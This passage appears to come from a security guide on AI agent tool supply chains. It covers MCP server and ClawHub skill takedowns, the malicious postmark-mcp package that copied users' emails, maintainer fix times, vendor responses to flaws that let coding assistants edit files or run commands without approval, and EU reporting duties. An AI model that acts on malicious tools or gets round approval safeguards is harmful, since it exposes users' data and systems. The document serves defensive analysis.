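A server stays in the settings of the hosts that use it even after every catalogue has dropped it. *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, from the hosting service mctx, tells users to open each application and remove the server by hand. To report a malicious server, a user has to contact the package registry that stores its code and then open an issue with the MCP registry, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation.

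The policy also states that the registry won't remove servers with security vulnerabilities. That is defensible for a registry meant to stay open, since many flaws are minor and the author may be about to fix them. But a host can't assume that a listed server has no known serious flaws.

ClawHub has more control because it hosts the skills. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), it compares each skill's digest with VirusTotal's database and uploads unknown skills for analysis. ClawHub approves skills the scan finds benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones, and it rescans all active skills daily. Banning a publisher can remove many skills at once. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single account that consistently used them to deliver malware.

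Between February and May, after this scanning began, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Another security company had publicly disclosed one of them in March, but it was still available to download in mid-May. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate from these five. The two-month delay is more informative than the count, because the skill had already been found.

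Two of the skills, published on 17 May, followed the same pattern as more than 300 from the ClawHavoc campaign but used new servers. Checking skills against a list of known digests can't detect near copies like these. Another skill fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change them at any time. Deleting that skill from ClawHub doesn't protect people who have already installed it.

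If a skill's flaw is accidental rather than malicious, OpenClaw's *Security* page tells people to report it directly to the skill's publisher. Skills with accidental flaws are far more common than malicious ones. An audit cited by Qu and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, or about 11,000. Users of these skills depend largely on the publishers to tell them about flaws.

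### The postmark-mcp package

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and imitated that company's own software. ThaiCERT, a Thai government security team, reports in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) that a developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later. That version sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

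Koi, the security company that discovered the copying, says versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked perfectly, which led users to trust the package. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, those versions spanned only two days, so a long list of version numbers is poor evidence that a tool has a long track record.

The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but existing installations kept copying emails, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. Paubox counts 1,643 downloads before the removal. Koi estimated that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have leaked, but it based this range on download counts, so the true number could be lower.

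On 26 September, nine days after the harmful release, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package in a public database that software can read, with 1.0.16 as the first harmful version. A host that checked its installed tools against this database could have blocked the package that day, without waiting for its user to learn of the problem.

Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised anyone who had used the package since mid-September to assume exposure. It also told them to uninstall the package, replace every credential they had ever sent through it, and search their email logs for copies to the outside address. The search was possible only for users who had kept their logs. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the leak but still had good reason to remove the package, because its author had added malicious code to a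 later version.

### How maintainers answer vulnerability reports

Most unsafe tools are the result of honest mistakes by their authors. Shi, Fu and colleagues examined how such authors respond in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, 35 from the US national vulnerability database and 18 from reports on the projects' own pages.

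| Maintainers' reaction | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Replied but didn't fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| Didn't reply | 3 | 5.7% |

The fixes took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. The unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their total exposure will be longer. Both averages come from a small sample, and a few slow cases could have raised them considerably. They also exclude any time a maintainer spent on a private report before it became public, and the time users took to install the fix.

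A company should suspend unattended use of a tool when it learns of a flaw, without waiting for the fix. If it left the tool running at 400 calls a day until the average fix arrived, it would make about 14,900 calls to a tool with a publicly known flaw.

It should also test any fix, because four of the 41 fixes left the vulnerability exploitable. Another 12 vulnerabilities had no fix, so 16 of the 53 (30%) remained open. Reviewers have a lot to check, since the average fix changed about 204 lines of code in three or four files.

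As a stopgap, Shi, Fu and colleagues propose adding security warnings to a tool's description and having the model reconsider each call before making it. In their test with GPT-4o, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded. This helps someone who can't change a server's code. But the flaw is still there, and the protection depends on how the model responds to the warning. These measures therefore don't justify running the tool unattended on the assumption that every permitted call is safe.

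### Fixes, silence and a dispute

Large vendors also differ in how they respond when a host is at fault. In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that six AI coding assistants could change files without the user's informed approval. The Hacker News lists each vendor's position at the time of publication.

| Response | Products |
|---|---|
| Released a fix | Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Google Antigravity |
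| Acknowledged the problem, with no fix yet | Augment, Windsurf |
| Disputed that it was a flaw | Claude Code |

Anthropic told Wiz that the case was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the project folder and had then approved the edit. It also said that Claude Code had shown a relevant warning since early February, before Wiz's private report, and that the warning was routine hardening.

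Anthropic is right that no host can fully protect someone who trusts a malicious project. Its argument that the user gave approval is weaker, because people can consent only to what a prompt shows them. For a company that uses these products, the label matters less than whether its installed version has the protection. By that measure, Claude Code users were better off in July than users of the two products whose vendors had accepted the report but not fixed the problem. The label does matter for automated monitoring, because a flaw the vendor disputes may never appear in the databases a host checks.

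Between 13 and 16 October, five more advisories described coding agents and an agent-building kit whose safeguards failed to stop unapproved commands. Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) reports that Mistral had fixed its product, Vibe, a month before the advisory appeared, and Anthropic had fixed its kit three months before. Publishing the details late gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw. But users who pin a version and update only for a stated reason were given no reason to update during those months. The company can reduce this risk by reviewing new releases on a schedule, even when their notes mention no security problem.

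Another of the products, Roo Code, will never get a fix. Its developers released the last version on 15 May and closed the project the next day, and the flaw affects every version. People can still install and run it. Approval for a discontinued tool or host should therefore end when support does, since nobody will fix flaws found later. For a fourth product, Z.ai's ZCode, it is unclear from the advisory whether newer versions fix the flaw.

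### Reporting duties in the European Union

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of the products it covers to report, by set deadlines, any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

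| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The duties cover products already on the market. Small firms still have to send the early warning but don't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

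Under the Act, a manufacturer is anyone who markets software or connected hardware in the EU under their own name in the course of business. The Act also covers any online service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work. A remote MCP server offered only as a separate online service may fall outside the Act. A volunteer who publishes a free server with no commercial purpose also falls outside it, which probably excludes many of the servers in public registries. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties.

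The Act also leaves out flaws that only researchers have found. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used the July flaws in a real attack, so the vendors wouldn't have had to report them even if the duties had already applied.

In the email example, the broadband company uses the tool but doesn't make it, so the Act doesn't require it to report anything. If the company is in the EU, however, data protection law normally gives it 72 hours after discovering the leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put customers at risk. The engineer would have until the morning of 16 March to work out whose details the tool had copied.
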